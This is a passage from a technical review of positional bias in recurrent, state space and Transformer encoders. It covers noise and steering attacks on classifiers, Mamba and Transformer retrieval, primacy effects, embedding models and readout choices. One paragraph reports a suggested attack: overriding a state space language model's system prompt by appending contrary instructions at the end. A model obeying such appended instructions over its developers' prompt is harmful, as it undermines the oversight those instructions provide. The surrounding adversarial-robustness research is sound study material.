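### Steering a prediction takes more tokens than ruining it

In a second test, the researchers tried to make the models give a particular wrong answer. They chose a target class, such as horse. For each image from the other classes, they picked a random horse picture and copied its first or last pixels into the same positions in the image. The attack succeeded if the model answered "horse".

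The recurrent models gave the target answer much more often when the copied pixels came last. For the Transformer, the attack had similar success rates whether the pixels came first or last. The pattern held for other target classes. However, these attacks replaced 256 or 480 tokens, which is 25% or 47% of the picture. Wang and colleagues report that replacing fewer than 256 tokens generally had little success.

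One row of noise reduced Mamba's accuracy almost to chance, but one row of real horse pixels was generally not enough to make a model answer "horse". If the last row mattered so much only because the model gave its content the most weight, the horse pixels should have worked better. The noise probably did part of its damage by being unlike anything in the training data, which may have pushed the state into a region where the classifier is unreliable. Pushing a state away from its normal value is also easier than pushing it to a chosen one, as the count of reachable directions suggested.

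### Influence and retrieval in language models

Wang and colleagues also computed influence scores for Mamba language models and plotted the logarithm of the scores against the distance between input and output. The curves were nearly straight, which indicates exponential decay, as expected from their Theorem 3.1. This held for models of several sizes, both before and throughout training. Since the decay was present before the models had seen any text, the statistics of language cannot be its only cause.

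The comparison models were Pythia Transformer language models with about 150 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Pythia's last output depended strongly on tokens at the beginning and end of the text and less on those in the middle, while Mamba's depended mostly on the nearest tokens. Even within the last 128 tokens, the ratio of Mamba's influence scores to Pythia's fell roughly exponentially with distance. But a model can retain a fact from an early token even when that token's influence score is very low.

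A retrieval test addresses that question more directly. The researchers inserted a false statement, such as that the capital of France is Madrid, at different points in a long document, then asked for the capital of France. Because the statement was false, a model could give the expected answer only by using the document. Mamba-Codestral-7B did better when the statement was near the end than when it was near the beginning. Mistral-7B, a Transformer, did about equally well at every position. The comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, though, because Mamba-Codestral is a code model and Mistral-7B is a general-purpose model.

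Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could get around a state space language model's system prompt, the instructions that developers put before a user's text, by adding contrary instructions at the end. They also suggest that fine-tuning may not fix this, because the bias is built into the architecture. They infer this from the image experiments and the theorem, and did not test it on a language model with a system prompt. A system prompt is also at the very beginning of the context, where several other studies have found that Mamba models recall information well.

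### Models that remember the first items best

Morita (2025), in *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, used a memory test from psychology. A single-layer S4 model read a list of 64, 128 or 256 different integers, drawn from 4,096 possible values. It then read a series of query numbers and had to decide whether each had been in the list. On average, half of the training queries were from the list. The test data paired every list position with every query position, so the effect of an item's place in the list could be separated from the effect of the delay before its query.

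The S4 model recognised the first items best. Its accuracy on them barely declined during the queries, except with lists of 256 items, which exceeded its capacity. The model did worst on the last items when their queries came soon after the list ended, which is the opposite of a recency bias. An LSTM trained on the same task was equally accurate at all positions.

Morita attributes the primacy effect mainly to the step size. The effect remained when he froze the state and input matrices at their starting values, leaving the step size as the only trainable parameter that affected how the state evolves. Training moved most step sizes below about 0.03, and longer lists led to smaller ones. When he froze the step sizes instead, the model failed to learn the task. Small steps slow the decay, but they also make neighbouring items harder to tell apart.

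This explains how old items can survive, but Morita leaves open why the newest ones do worst. One possibility, which he does not test, is that the output combines coordinates with different decay rates. Suppose it subtracts a coordinate that halves at every step from one that keeps 90%. An item k steps back then has a weight of 0.9^k − 0.5^k:

```
k        0     1     2     3     4     10
weight   0   0.40  0.56  0.60  0.59  0.35
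```

Both coordinates decay from the first step, but the newest item has no effect on the output and the item three steps back has the largest effect. Therefore, even when the state decays, the output may not depend most on the most recent items.

The result may not extend to newer models. Mamba, xLSTM and the Transformer all reached perfect accuracy on the hardest version of the task, so the task could not show any position effect in them.

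Results are similar in free recall, where a model has to list, in any order, the items it has read. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) reports that a recurrent model trained on this task had near-perfect recall near the beginning of the list and usually began its answer with the first item. The paper also tested T5, a Transformer whose encoder reads the list in both directions. T5 was about equally likely to start from any item and showed no primacy effect. The paper concludes that primacy may largely come from autoregressive design, in which each step depends only on earlier ones, and links recency to training data that often require recent information. But the two models differ in more than reading direction, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

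In both studies, old items were as useful as new ones for the training task. Training under that condition tends to slow the decay, as Morita's step sizes show. A classifier for hospital records might instead learn fast decay if the last few hours best predict the outcome.

### Primacy in pretrained Mamba models

Models trained on ordinary text can favour the beginning too. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* tested Falcon Mamba 7B and Mamba 1.4B with lists of 8 to 128 short statements, such as "Mike likes Sara". The last line repeated the start of one statement, and the model had to complete it. Recall was best at the beginning and end of the list and worst in the middle.

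To explain the good recall of early items, the researchers looked for channels with slow decay. For each state coordinate, they multiplied all the decay factors after the first step, which gives the share of the first token's contribution that remains at the end. They classed a channel as long-term memory if this share was at least 0.7 in more than 70% of its coordinates. These channels were few and concentrated in certain layers, especially layer 17 of Falcon Mamba. They then set these channels' decay factors to zero while the model read the first statement. Recall of that statement dropped sharply, but it stayed largely intact when they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen channels. This is good evidence that the selected channels help store early items.

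Such channels are compatible with exponential decay, because the theorem's bound depends on the slowest-decaying coordinate. They may also explain how a model can recall the first sentence of its input even though its influence scores fall quickly on average.

The recency effect was more fragile. Inserting random tokens between the list and the question lowered accuracy at all positions, most of all for the recent ones. The advantage therefore belongs to whatever the model read last, so the last useful item can lose it when harmless filler follows.

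Recall in the middle of the list was also worse when every statement used the same verb than when the verbs varied. The researchers connect this with the step size, which they found to be smaller when tokens repeat often. They describe the result as greater forgetting, but a smaller step size makes Mamba forget more slowly. It also makes Mamba write new items more weakly, which seems to explain their measurements better.

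Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, removed meaning from the test by using prompts of random tokens. One token, the anchor, appeared several times in each prompt, including at the end. They then measured how much probability the model gave to each token that had followed an earlier anchor. They averaged over thousands of random prompts, so differences between positions could not come from particular words.

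All seven models that Bajaj and colleagues tested tended to repeat what had followed the anchor, but they differed in which occurrences of the anchor they repeated from most. Falcon-Mamba repeated more from early occurrences. Mistral-7B repeated more from late ones, although it had retrieved equally well from all positions in the test by Wang and colleagues. RecurrentGemma, which combines recurrence with local attention, repeated more from both early and late occurrences. Bajaj and colleagues found no pattern that consistently separated Transformers from recurrent models.

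In a second experiment, they hid five short token sequences in long stretches of random tokens and asked the model to complete one of them. Mamba and Falcon-Mamba were less reliable than the other models, especially when the sequence was near the end of the prompt. They also found a small set of channels that the models depended on for the first task. Removing the 5% of channels with the highest attribution scores cut the signal by 98% in the small Mamba model and 93% in Falcon-Mamba, compared with 6% and 11% for random channels. Removing 1% gave inconsistent results, and in Falcon-Mamba removing random channels had a larger effect.

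*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) rewrites Mamba's output as a weighted sum of its inputs, much like attention. It also finds a preference for the first token in Falcon-Mamba-7B, where that token's score grows with depth and exceeds the scores of all other positions. Three of these studies thus find a preference for early tokens using different methods, but all three tested Falcon-Mamba or a close relative, so they are not independent pieces of evidence about recurrent models in general. Mamba-Codestral showed the opposite preference in its retrieval test.

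What survives in the hidden state also depends on the kind of text, not only on its position. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) reports that reconstructions of the input text from Mamba's hidden states lost much more of the mathematical tokens, organisation names and non-standard dialects of English than of other text. A fair comparison of positions therefore has to use the same kinds of tokens at each one, as Bajaj and colleagues did.

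These recall tests do not directly contradict the noise experiment, because they measure whether a model can retrieve an early item when the rest of the input is harmless. A model that passes such a test can still lose the item if a late input erases the channel holding it.

### Old content that doesn't fade

Some language models keep early tokens too well. In *Stuffed Mamba*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba in which each head, a separate part of a layer's state, has one decay factor per step. They multiplied these factors over 8,000 tokens. Three of the eight heads they plotted from layer 38 still kept more than 0.997 of the first token's contribution. This implies an average factor of about 0.9999996 per step, so these heads have almost no recency bias at this length.

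With a decay factor below 1, an early token cannot weigh more than an equally strong later one. When models miss recent tokens, the cause is interference between stored items, which grows as the state fills with old content. Chen and colleagues asked models to find a five-digit number in a long text. All but the smallest model were nearly perfect up to 8,000 tokens, their training length. Beyond 16,000, accuracy was poor or zero, and the models missed even numbers that had appeared very recently.

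To check the cause, the researchers made the model forget slightly more, without retraining it, by multiplying each decay factor by 0.9999 and each write by 0.75. This improved predictions on long texts but worsened them on short ones. The change to the decay factor is tiny at each step, but over 8,000 steps it reduces old content to about 45%.

Chen and colleagues argue that the models never learned to forget because their training texts were too short to fill the state. A model they trained on 512-token texts forgot old content well at first but gradually lost the ability during training. The length of training text a model needed to learn to forget grew in proportion to the size of its state.

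Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, measured the dependence on early tokens more directly. They compared the model's prediction for the next token after a full text with its prediction after the same text without its first t tokens. The distance between the two, which they call Effective Remembrance, runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for entirely different ones:

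```
EffRem_T(t) = ½ Σ_v | q(v | x_0 ... x_T) − q(v | x_t ... x_T) |
```

Here q is the predicted probability of the token v. A Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters had high values even for small t on texts four times as long as its training texts. For ordinary text, one would expect values near 0 when t is small, because removing the opening words should hardly change a prediction thousands of tokens later. Removing the opening tokens also changes which token the model processes first from an empty state, so the measure doesn't separate the effect of the opening's content from the effect of which token comes first.

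The researchers attribute this to training that always began with an empty state and covered only short texts, so the models adapted too closely to the states that occur early in a text. They tested this explanation by continuing the training with the final state of one text as the starting state for another. After 500 such steps, about 0.1% of the original training, models trained on texts of 2,000 tokens worked on texts of 128,000 and no longer depended excessively on the opening. Consistent with this explanation, *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* reports that starting layer 31 of Falcon Mamba from random values instead of zeros improved recall in the middle of the list and flattened the U-shaped curve.

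Much of the position effect depends on training. The same architecture can favour recent or early content depending on the length of its training texts and the state it started from.

### When every step counts towards the result

In control, early attacks can do more harm even if their effect on the state fades quickly. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four agents from the Dreamer family, which learn to control simulated bodies and robot arms from camera images. These agents encode each image and use it to update a recurrent state. They use that state to choose the next action and predict what will happen.

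The attacks were white-box, and the attacker could change each pixel of a frame by a limited amount. In one of the five attacks, called the dynamics-consistency attack, the attacker chose the pixels to widen the gap between the agent's two estimates of the current situation. The agent computes one estimate from its previous state alone and the other from that state and the new image. The researchers tested attack timing on four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated physical problems. In the table, a score of 1 would mean the maximum reward at every attack strength.

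| Frames attacked | Dreamer | R2-Dreamer | Dreamer-InfoNCE | Dreamer-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.585 | 0.607 | 0.513 | 0.505 |
| First half | 0.748 | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.703 |
| Second half | 0.802 | 0.826 | 0.803 | 0.783 |
| Every second frame | 0.803 | 0.804 | 0.773 | 0.757 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.950 | 0.959 | 0.925 | 0.926 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.942 | 0.946 |

All four agents did worse when the attack came in the first half of the episode than in the second, although both halves contained the same number of frames. R2-Dreamer and Dreamer-InfoNCE showed this pattern under all five attacks. With random noise, the difference was small, at most 0.025 for any agent.

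The reversal comes mainly from how the researchers measured harm. They added up the reward from every step of the episode, and an early mistake could reduce the reward at many later steps. When a classifier reads only the final state, the steps in between aren't scored.

The one-coordinate encoder with a weight of 0.9 shows how much position matters. Suppose it runs for 100 steps, with a disturbance of 1 added to the input at every step in one half of the sequence.

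| Disturbed steps | Shift in the final state | Sum of the shifts in all 100 states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 0.05 | 500 |
| 51 to 100 | 9.95 | 410 |

The late disturbance changes the final state almost 200 times as much as the early one does. Summed over all states, however, the early disturbance's effect is about 22% larger, because more of it occurs before the sequence ends. Both columns use the same encoder and disturbance.

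Zhang and colleagues point out that a late attack has less of the episode left to affect. They also argue that early attacks corrupt the agent's recurrent state before it has settled, and that the errors then persist. Their experiment can't separate the effect of these errors from that of lasting changes to the simulated world. For example, a robot that loses its balance in an early attack has to get up again even if its memory has fully recovered. A comparison with an agent without memory would help, but all four agents had a recurrent state.

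The attacks on isolated frames suggest that the state recovers fairly quickly. Attacking every second frame did substantial harm, but attacking every fourth frame left scores between 0.925 and 0.959, close to the 0.946 to 0.966 for random noise at the same frames. Three clean frames in a row were apparently enough for the agents to correct most of the error, so lasting corruption of the memory is less likely to explain most of the difference between the two halves.

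The position effect would reverse in the same way for the hospital encoder if it issued a risk estimate every hour instead of once at the end. With a quickly fading state, a false reading at hour 5 might cause several wrong estimates before hour 15 but have no effect at hour 48. The same false reading at hour 48 would affect only the final estimate, which is the only one that counts when the model gives a single estimate for the whole stay.

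## How do feedforward encoders differ, and how much depends on reading only the last state?

A feedforward encoder represents the 48-hour hospital record without a chain of updates, so hour 1 cannot fade merely because 47 hours follow it. Training can still make some hours count more than others, and widely used text encoders without recurrence have clear position biases. Recurrent encoders can lose most of their bias towards the end if the readout uses all the states instead of only the last one.

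### From one changed hour to the representation

The simplest feedforward encoder is a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that receives the record as one list of 912 numbers. Its first layer has a separate block of weights W_s for each hour:

```
r = tanh(W_1 x_1 + W_2 x_2 + ... + W_48 x_48 + b)

∂r/∂x_s = D W_s
```

The matrix of tanh slopes, D, is the same for every hour, and any further layers multiply every hour's derivative by the same matrices. The derivatives can therefore differ between hours only through each hour's own block of weights, and nothing in the architecture makes W_48 larger than W_1. With 128 units, however, this layer has 116,736 weights, compared with 18,816 in a plain RNN that uses the same W and U at every hour.

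The blocks also learn separately, because the training gradient for each block is proportional to the values at its hour. A patient whose record starts with zeros as filler therefore contributes nothing to the gradient for W_1. In at least half of the hospital records, the first 16 hours are filler. If that filler were zero, the blocks for those hours would learn from at most half the patients and would keep more of their random starting values.

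A convolutional network applies one small filter at every hour and then pools the results. With a filter three hours wide and four layers, the output at each hour depends on nine hours of the record. A change in one hour can therefore alter at most nine of the 48 output vectors, whether it occurs at hour 10 or hour 40. Fewer filter positions cover the first and last hours, so under average pooling they tend to have slightly less influence than the hours in the middle.

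The type of pooling determines how much damage the nine altered vectors can do. If their entries lie between −1 and 1, they can shift each coordinate of an average by at most 2 × 9/48, or 0.375. With max pooling, a single altered vector can raise a coordinate to 1 whatever the others contain, but no alteration can lower it below the largest value among the 39 unaltered vectors in that coordinate.

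In a Transformer encoder, each attention layer computes weighted averages over all positions. Suppose the representation comes from one particular token, the reading token. It gives position s a weight a_s, which grows exponentially with a matching score between the two tokens. If position s contributes the content v_s = V x_s, the average z and its derivative are:

```
z = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + ... + a_T v_T

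∂z/∂x_s = a_s [ V + (v_s − z) g_sᵀ ]
```

The vector g_s is the derivative of the matching score with respect to x_s, and the formula holds for every position except the reading token's own. The first term in the brackets passes on the changed content. The second arises because changing a token also changes how much attention it receives. Both terms are proportional to a_s, and the distance between the tokens does not appear in the formula. In a six-layer encoder, a change at either hour 1 or hour 48 passes through at most six layers.

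Direct access also makes it easy for one position to take most of the weight. If all 48 hours have the same matching score, each gets about 2% of the weight. Raising one hour's score by 6 increases its share to about 90%. An LSTM can similarly lose earlier information when a late input closes the forget gate, but in the Transformer an input at any hour can displace the others.

Attention by itself ignores order, so Transformers need some form of position encoding. One form, ALiBi, lowers the matching score in proportion to the distance between two tokens. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, a token 47 steps away gets about 1% of the weight that an identical adjacent token would get, which is close to the 0.7% that remains in a recurrent encoder with a contraction factor of 0.9. ALiBi's decay depends on distance from whichever token is attending, so it does not favour late inputs if the encoder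 averages over all tokens at the end.

### Feedforward encoders learn position biases of their own

An embedding model turns a text into one vector, so that a search engine can compare texts by the angle between their vectors. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, tested six open models and a commercial one by inserting meaningless placeholder text into documents. They computed the cosine similarity between the vectors of the original and altered documents, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction. The table gives the average similarities for the open models when the insertion made up 20% of the altered document.

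| Position encoding | Inserted at the start | Inserted at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute (a vector added for each position) | 0.885 | 0.963 |
| Rotary (a rotation that depends on position) | 0.819 | 0.968 |
| ALiBi | 0.981 | 0.999 |

Corruption at the start did more harm than corruption at the end in all three groups, the reverse of Mamba's result in the image test. Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the gap. An insertion at the start moves every original word to a later position, which an insertion at the end does not do. And when a text was too long for a model, the researchers cut it from the end, which could remove an insertion placed there.

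Lee and colleagues also expressed each document's vector as a weighted sum of its sentence vectors. Earlier sentences tended to get larger weights even in shuffled documents, so the bias does not depend on where the test documents put their main points. The correlations between position and weight in the shuffled documents were small, from −0.08 to −0.13, so position explained less than 2% of the variation. Shuffling does not explain how the models acquired the bias.

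*PosIR* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten embedding models on 310 datasets in ten languages. It separated the effect of a passage's position from that of document length by comparing only searches whose target documents had similar lengths. Most models did better when the relevant passage came early, and this bias grew with document length. One model, NV-Embed-v2, favoured late passages.

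*Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) lists three possible causes of the bias toward early text: the truncation of training texts, contrastive training, and writers' habit of putting the main point first. Attention patterns also explain part of the bias. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) studied mGTE, which uses the state of a marker at the start of the text as the embedding, and found that the marker attended more to the first 128 tokens than to any later block of the same size. But these attention profiles only partly matched the measured bias.

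The best evidence about the cause comes from an experiment that changed only the training data. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, divided Wikipedia articles into three equal parts and had a language model write questions that only one part could answer. They then took eight pretrained Transformers and trained four separate versions of each to find the right article for a question. Each version used about 41,000 examples, with the answers all at the beginning, all in the middle, all at the end, or evenly spread.

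In all eight models, the direction of the bias followed the training data. Yu and colleagues measured the size of the bias by dividing the search score at the worst position by the score at the best and subtracting the result from 1. A sensitivity of 0 means position makes no difference. The table gives the sensitivity of four of the models.

| Model | Readout | Answers at the beginning | Middle | End | Evenly spread |
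|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | first token | 0.281 | 0.371 | 0.533 | 0.136 |
| Longformer-base | mean | 0.304 | 0.236 | 0.331 | 0.143 |
| GPT-2-medium | last token | 0.592 | 0.233 | 0.431 | 0.080 |
| BLOOM-560M | last token | 0.536 | 0.290 | 0.431 | 0.080 |

Training on evenly spread answers reduced the sensitivity to position with little or no loss in search performance. BERT-base had a higher average search score after training on this set (0.487) than on any of the other three (0.408 to 0.438). Before this training, the bias also varied with architecture. Models with bidirectional attention leaned slightly towards early text, while those in which each token can attend only to earlier ones leaned towards late text.

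Yu and colleagues explain the learned bias as a shortcut. If every relevant passage in the training data comes early, a model can tell good matches from bad ones partly by the opening text, and training rewards this. MS MARCO, a standard dataset for training search models, has this skew. This suggests that many embedding models favour early text because of their training data, and that an otherwise identical model trained on different data could favour late text.

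### A contracting encoder amounts to a sliding window

A feedforward model can also approximate a recurrent encoder that contracts. Miller and Hardt proved that the encoder's final state is nearly the same as that of a model that receives only the last k inputs. They call any model with such a limited window feedforward. The one in their proof runs the original recurrence from a zero state for the last k steps, which makes it a k-layer network whose layers share their weights.

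The result (their Lemma 1) assumes that no input is longer than B, that a change in the input changes the new state by at most L times as much, and that a zero state with a zero input stays at zero. The proof has three steps:

1. Each update shrinks the old state by at least the factor λ and adds at most LB. The state can therefore never be longer than LB(1 + λ + λ² + ...), which is LB/(1 − λ).
2. At k steps before the end, the full model is in some state and the truncated model is at zero. The distance between them is at most LB/(1 − λ).
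3. Both models then receive the same k inputs, and each update multiplies the distance by at most λ.

```
‖h_T − h_T^(k)‖ ≤ λ^k · LB / (1 − λ)
```

Suppose LB is 1 and we accept an error of 0.01. The bound then requires a window of 8 steps at λ = 0.5, 28 steps at 0.8, 66 steps at 0.9 and 917 steps at 0.99. For the hospital record, the last 28 hours would be enough at λ = 0.8. At 0.9 the required window is longer than the record, so the lemma doesn't justify any truncation.

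Whether late inputs dominate depends on the function the network computes, not on recurrence, and a feedforward network can compute nearly the same function as a recurrent one. Suppose an engineer replaces a contracting LSTM with a feedforward copy whose representation differs from the original's by at most ε on every permitted input. An attack that shifts the LSTM's representation by some distance then shifts the copy's by at least that distance minus 2ε. Changing the architecture therefore helps against such attacks only if the new network learns a different function.

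Miller and Hardt extend the result to training. If the step size of gradient descent falls in proportion to 1/t, and k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, the full and truncated models end up making almost the same predictions. But without weight sharing, a feedforward version of the truncated model needs k times as many weights as the recurrent one.

Whether all this applies to a trained network depends on whether the network contracts. The researchers tested their unconstrained LSTM language models on inputs from the dataset, searching for the pair of states whose distance would shrink least. In the character-level model, the combined effect of about 80 consecutive updates brought even the worst pair they found closer together. The word-level model needed about 100. These LSTMs therefore contracted slowly on ordinary text, but an attacker's inputs need not resemble the dataset.

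Based on such results, Miller and Hardt conjectured that feedforward networks can always approximate the recurrent networks people train in practice. Newer models make this doubtful. For the slowest-fading Mamba-2 heads, whose decay factor averages about 0.9999996, the lemma would require a window of about 48 million tokens.

### The same LSTM with different readouts

How much a late input matters also depends on which states the readout uses. In the one-coordinate encoder with a recurrent weight of 0.9, the final of 50 inputs far outweighs the first when the readout uses only the last state. With the same recurrence, the first input outweighs the final one if the readout averages all 50 states. The final input appears in only one state, so its weight in the average is 0.02. The first input appears in all of them, with decreasing strength, and its weight is 0.199.

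Maini and colleagues compared different readouts for a one-layer bidirectional LSTM by training it on four text classification tasks, including classifying IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. The version without pooling uses only the final states of the forward and backward passes. The others use the mean, the maximum or an attention-weighted sum of the hidden states.

Reading in both directions exposes both ends of the text to attack, since each end is the most recent input of one pass. The part with the least influence moves from the beginning to the middle. In a 240-word review, about the average length in the IMDb data, a word in the middle is some 120 updates from the end of either pass. If each update preserved 95% of the word's influence, about 0.2% would remain in either final state.

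After training on the first 500 reviews, the researchers measured the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at each position. Without pooling, the gradient fell to about 10⁻⁶ in the middle of the text. With a less favourable starting value for the forget gate, the gradient in the middle was about 10⁻¹⁵ times that at the ends. With pooling, it was almost the same at every position, because every state has a direct path to the output.

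The imbalance faded with training, but often too late to help. With 1,000 training reviews, the unpooled network reached 95% accuracy on those reviews while the gradient in the middle was still about 0.5% of the gradient at the end. By then it had fitted the training set mostly from the first and last words, so little error remained for it to learn from the rest. Its accuracy on new reviews was 64.7%, compared with 75.7% for the attention readout.

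In the clearest test, Maini and colleagues added random Wikipedia sentences to every review, in both training and testing, so that two thirds of the words were irrelevant. They placed the review at the left, in the middle or at the right of the text. The table gives the accuracy in per cent after training on 10,000 examples.

| Readout | Review alone | Review at the left | In the middle | At the right |
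|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two final states | 86.6 | 84.5 | 50.3 | 85.9 |
| Mean | 87.1 | 83.6 | 84.1 | 84.8 |
| Maximum | 87.8 | 86.9 | 86.0 | 87.2 |
| Attention | 89.0 | 86.9 | 86.7 | 87.1 |

When the review was in the middle of the input, the network that used the two final states did no better than guessing, while the same kind of LSTM with max-pooling scored 86.0%. With twice as many training examples, the network without pooling still scored only 50.1%. On Amazon product reviews with 20 categories, it scored 5.1%, also about chance, compared with 72.8% for max-pooling.

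The failure depended on length. With Amazon reviews of fewer than 100 words, placed in the middle of inputs that were again two thirds Wikipedia text, the unpooled network reached 37.9%, compared with 54.0% without the added text. The reviews in the middle were only a few dozen words from either end, close enough for some of the gradient to reach them.

Yu and colleagues could make every Transformer search model favour the middle by training it on answers in the middle, while the unpooled LSTM learned nothing from reviews in the middle. The comparison is uneven because the Transformers were pretrained. But the max-pooled LSTM, which like the unpooled one had no pretraining beyond its word vectors, learned the task, so recurrence alone was not the obstacle.

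The accuracy figures measure what the networks could learn rather than how much each word affects a trained model. Maini and colleagues tested each word's effect by replacing a few consecutive words with an unknown-word marker and recording the change in the model's confidence. In Yahoo Answers texts of 400 to 500 words, words near either end affected the unpooled network most, while the pooled networks showed no such bias. Even in texts of 50 to 60 words, the unpooled network depended mainly on the ends.

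Treating all positions alike doesn't make an encoder robust, however. In another test, the researchers trained on ordinary reviews and added the Wikipedia text only at test time. The mean readout, which weights all positions equally, lost a lot of accuracy. When two thirds of the states come from irrelevant sentences, they make up two thirds of the average. Max-pooling and attention lost much less accuracy because they can ignore most of the states.

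Maini and colleagues conclude from this test that an adversary could easily attack the middle of a text. Their other measurements suggest otherwise, at least for small changes of wording, because words in the middle barely affect the unpooled network. An adversary would gain more by adding text at both ends, which pushes the real content into the middle, where it has little effect.

The two ends aren't always equally exposed. With only 1,000 training examples, the unpooled network scored 67.6% with the review at the left and 53.5% with it at the right. With 10,000 examples, the gap almost disappeared. The researchers suspect it arose partly because reviews often open with an obvious verdict and partly because of the filler after short texts. Every LSTM in the study was bidirectional, so the results don't cover a single forward pass, where one would expect only the end to be exposed.

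### Transformers that use only the last token

Maini and colleagues left Transformers out of their main experiments. With pretrained models such as RoBERTa, the choice of pooling changed accuracy on IMDb by only about 0.2 points. They concluded that Transformers do not have the position biases that pooling reduces in LSTMs. This conclusion holds less well for Transformers that represent the input by its last token.

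Reading only the last token's state is common in models built from text generators, which use causal attention, meaning that each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. As *Causal2Vec* (2025) explains, only the last token can draw on the entire text. The choice of readout can matter a great deal. *M3DR* (2025) reports that a document search model built on Google's Gemma 3 scored 49.3 with the last token and 35.9 with the mean. But *Causal2Vec* notes that the last token's state depends heavily on the words near the end, and to offset this it also uses the state of another token that summarises the text.

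Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, measured the effect in GPT-2-large. They took 5,000 texts of up to 256 tokens and replaced ten tokens at the beginning, middle or end with random ones. For each version, they compared the final-token states with those of 5,000 other, uncorrupted texts using the sliced Wasserstein distance. This measure projects both sets of states onto many random lines and averages how far the points of one set must move along each line to match the other. In a separate test, they shuffled the ten tokens instead of replacing them.

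| Ten tokens affected | Replaced | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| At the beginning | 2.55 | 3.50 |
| In the middle | 3.75 | 2.65 |
| At the end | 23.92 | 23.56 |

Replacement at the end had about 14.5 times the effect of replacement at the beginning, after subtracting the distance for uncorrupted texts. Without that subtraction, the ratio is 9.4. Both ratios compare whole collections of texts, so they don't measure how much a single text's representation shifts. Late corruption clearly had a much larger effect than early corruption, even though this model has no recurrence.

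The harm jumps only when the corrupted tokens are at the end, unlike the pattern expected from a fading recurrent state. There is no consistent trend between the beginning and the middle, since replacement did more harm in the middle and shuffling did more at the beginning. One likely reason for the jump is that the corrupted tokens at the end can include the last token. Its content reaches the representation through connections that bypass the attention layers, and it also determines how much attention every other token receives. Corrupting only the last token, and then only the nine before it, would show how much this matters. The Transformer in the CIFAR-10 test fits this explanation, because its class token came after the pixels and remained free of noise.

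Training for next-word prediction probably also contributes, since the latest words usually help most with the next one. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, used ten-word windows to estimate how much the state at each position contributes to this prediction in four Transformers, from GPT-2 to Llama-3-8B. In the early layers, the last two positions accounted for 30–40% of the contribution, compared with 20% if all positions had counted equally. Scrambling the words left the pattern almost unchanged.

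Rahimi and colleagues found that the share of the latest positions grew with depth, until nearly all of it fell on the last word in the final layer. The final-layer result follows from the architecture, because the model computes its prediction only from that layer's state at the last position. This state can contain information from every earlier word, so the early layers are better evidence of how much the words themselves matter.

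The last-token state can respond weakly to early changes and still, in principle, identify the opening words. Kornhardt and colleagues cite a proof that two different texts almost never lead to exactly the same last-token state. However, the differences may be too faint for a classifier to extract. MAUVE, a score for the quality of generated text that usually relies on last-token states, failed to detect random tokens at the beginning of texts.

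Another experiment in the same paper gave the opposite result. Kornhardt and colleagues shuffled 20% of the tokens within the first or last 5% of each text, and this time represented each text by the whole distribution of its token states instead of the last token or a mean. The table gives the resulting distances, which are comparable only within a row.

| Model | Attention | No corruption | First 5% of text | Last 5% of text |
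|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-large | causal | 0.224 | 0.340 | 0.226 |
| OLMo-2-1B | causal | 0.870 | 2.048 | 0.913 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | causal | 0.914 | 1.937 | 0.946 |
| Dream-7B | bidirectional | 2.493 | 4.496 | 4.621 |

In GPT-2-large, corruption at the end now had almost no effect, while corruption at the beginning had a clear one. Causal attention explains the reversal. A change in the first 5% of a text can alter nearly every token state because all later tokens can attend to it, but a change in the last 5% can alter at most 5% of the states. Similarly, the first input had more weight in the average of 50 recurrent states because it could affect all of them. Dream-7B, in which every token can attend to every other, responded about equally to corruption at either end.

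Kornhardt and colleagues also tried to imitate bidirectional attention in OLMo-2-1B by giving it each text twice and using only the states from the second copy, where every token can attend to the whole first copy. They corrupted a small part of the text in both copies. With a single copy, corruption at the start had raised the distance by 88% and corruption at the end by 4%. With two copies, the increases were 59% and 118%, so the imbalance shrank and reversed. Adding a separator between the copies made the start dominate again, with increases of 126% and 12%.

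Training can also override a last-token readout's tendency to favour late inputs. In an experiment by Yu and colleagues, GPT-2-medium and BLOOM-560M used the last token, yet both came to favour early passages after training on examples with answers at the beginning. But the experiment measured how well the models found information in intact documents. A model that is best at finding early passages could still produce a badly distorted vector when someone corrupts the last few words.

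## Where in a sequence do attacks on recurrent networks strike?

In noise experiments, the experimenter decides in advance which inputs to corrupt. An attacker who can compute derivatives can use them to choose the positions, and those choices can show which inputs the network depends on. But many published attacks change every step or follow a fixed schedule, so we can learn little from their success rates about which positions matter.

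### The first attacks, on film reviews

In 2016, Papernot and colleagues showed that attacks designed for image classifiers also work on recurrent networks. The simplest of these, the fast gradient sign method, computes the derivative of the network's error with respect to each input number, then moves each number by the same small amount in the direction that raises the error. The method works the same way on a recurrent network once the attacker has unfolded the network's loop into a sequence of steps.

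A word can't be changed by a small amount, so for text the researchers used the derivatives only to guide their choice of replacement words. The network encoded each word as 128 numbers. To replace a word, they looked for the dictionary entry whose numbers differed from the original's in the directions the derivatives indicated. They kept replacing words until the predicted class changed.

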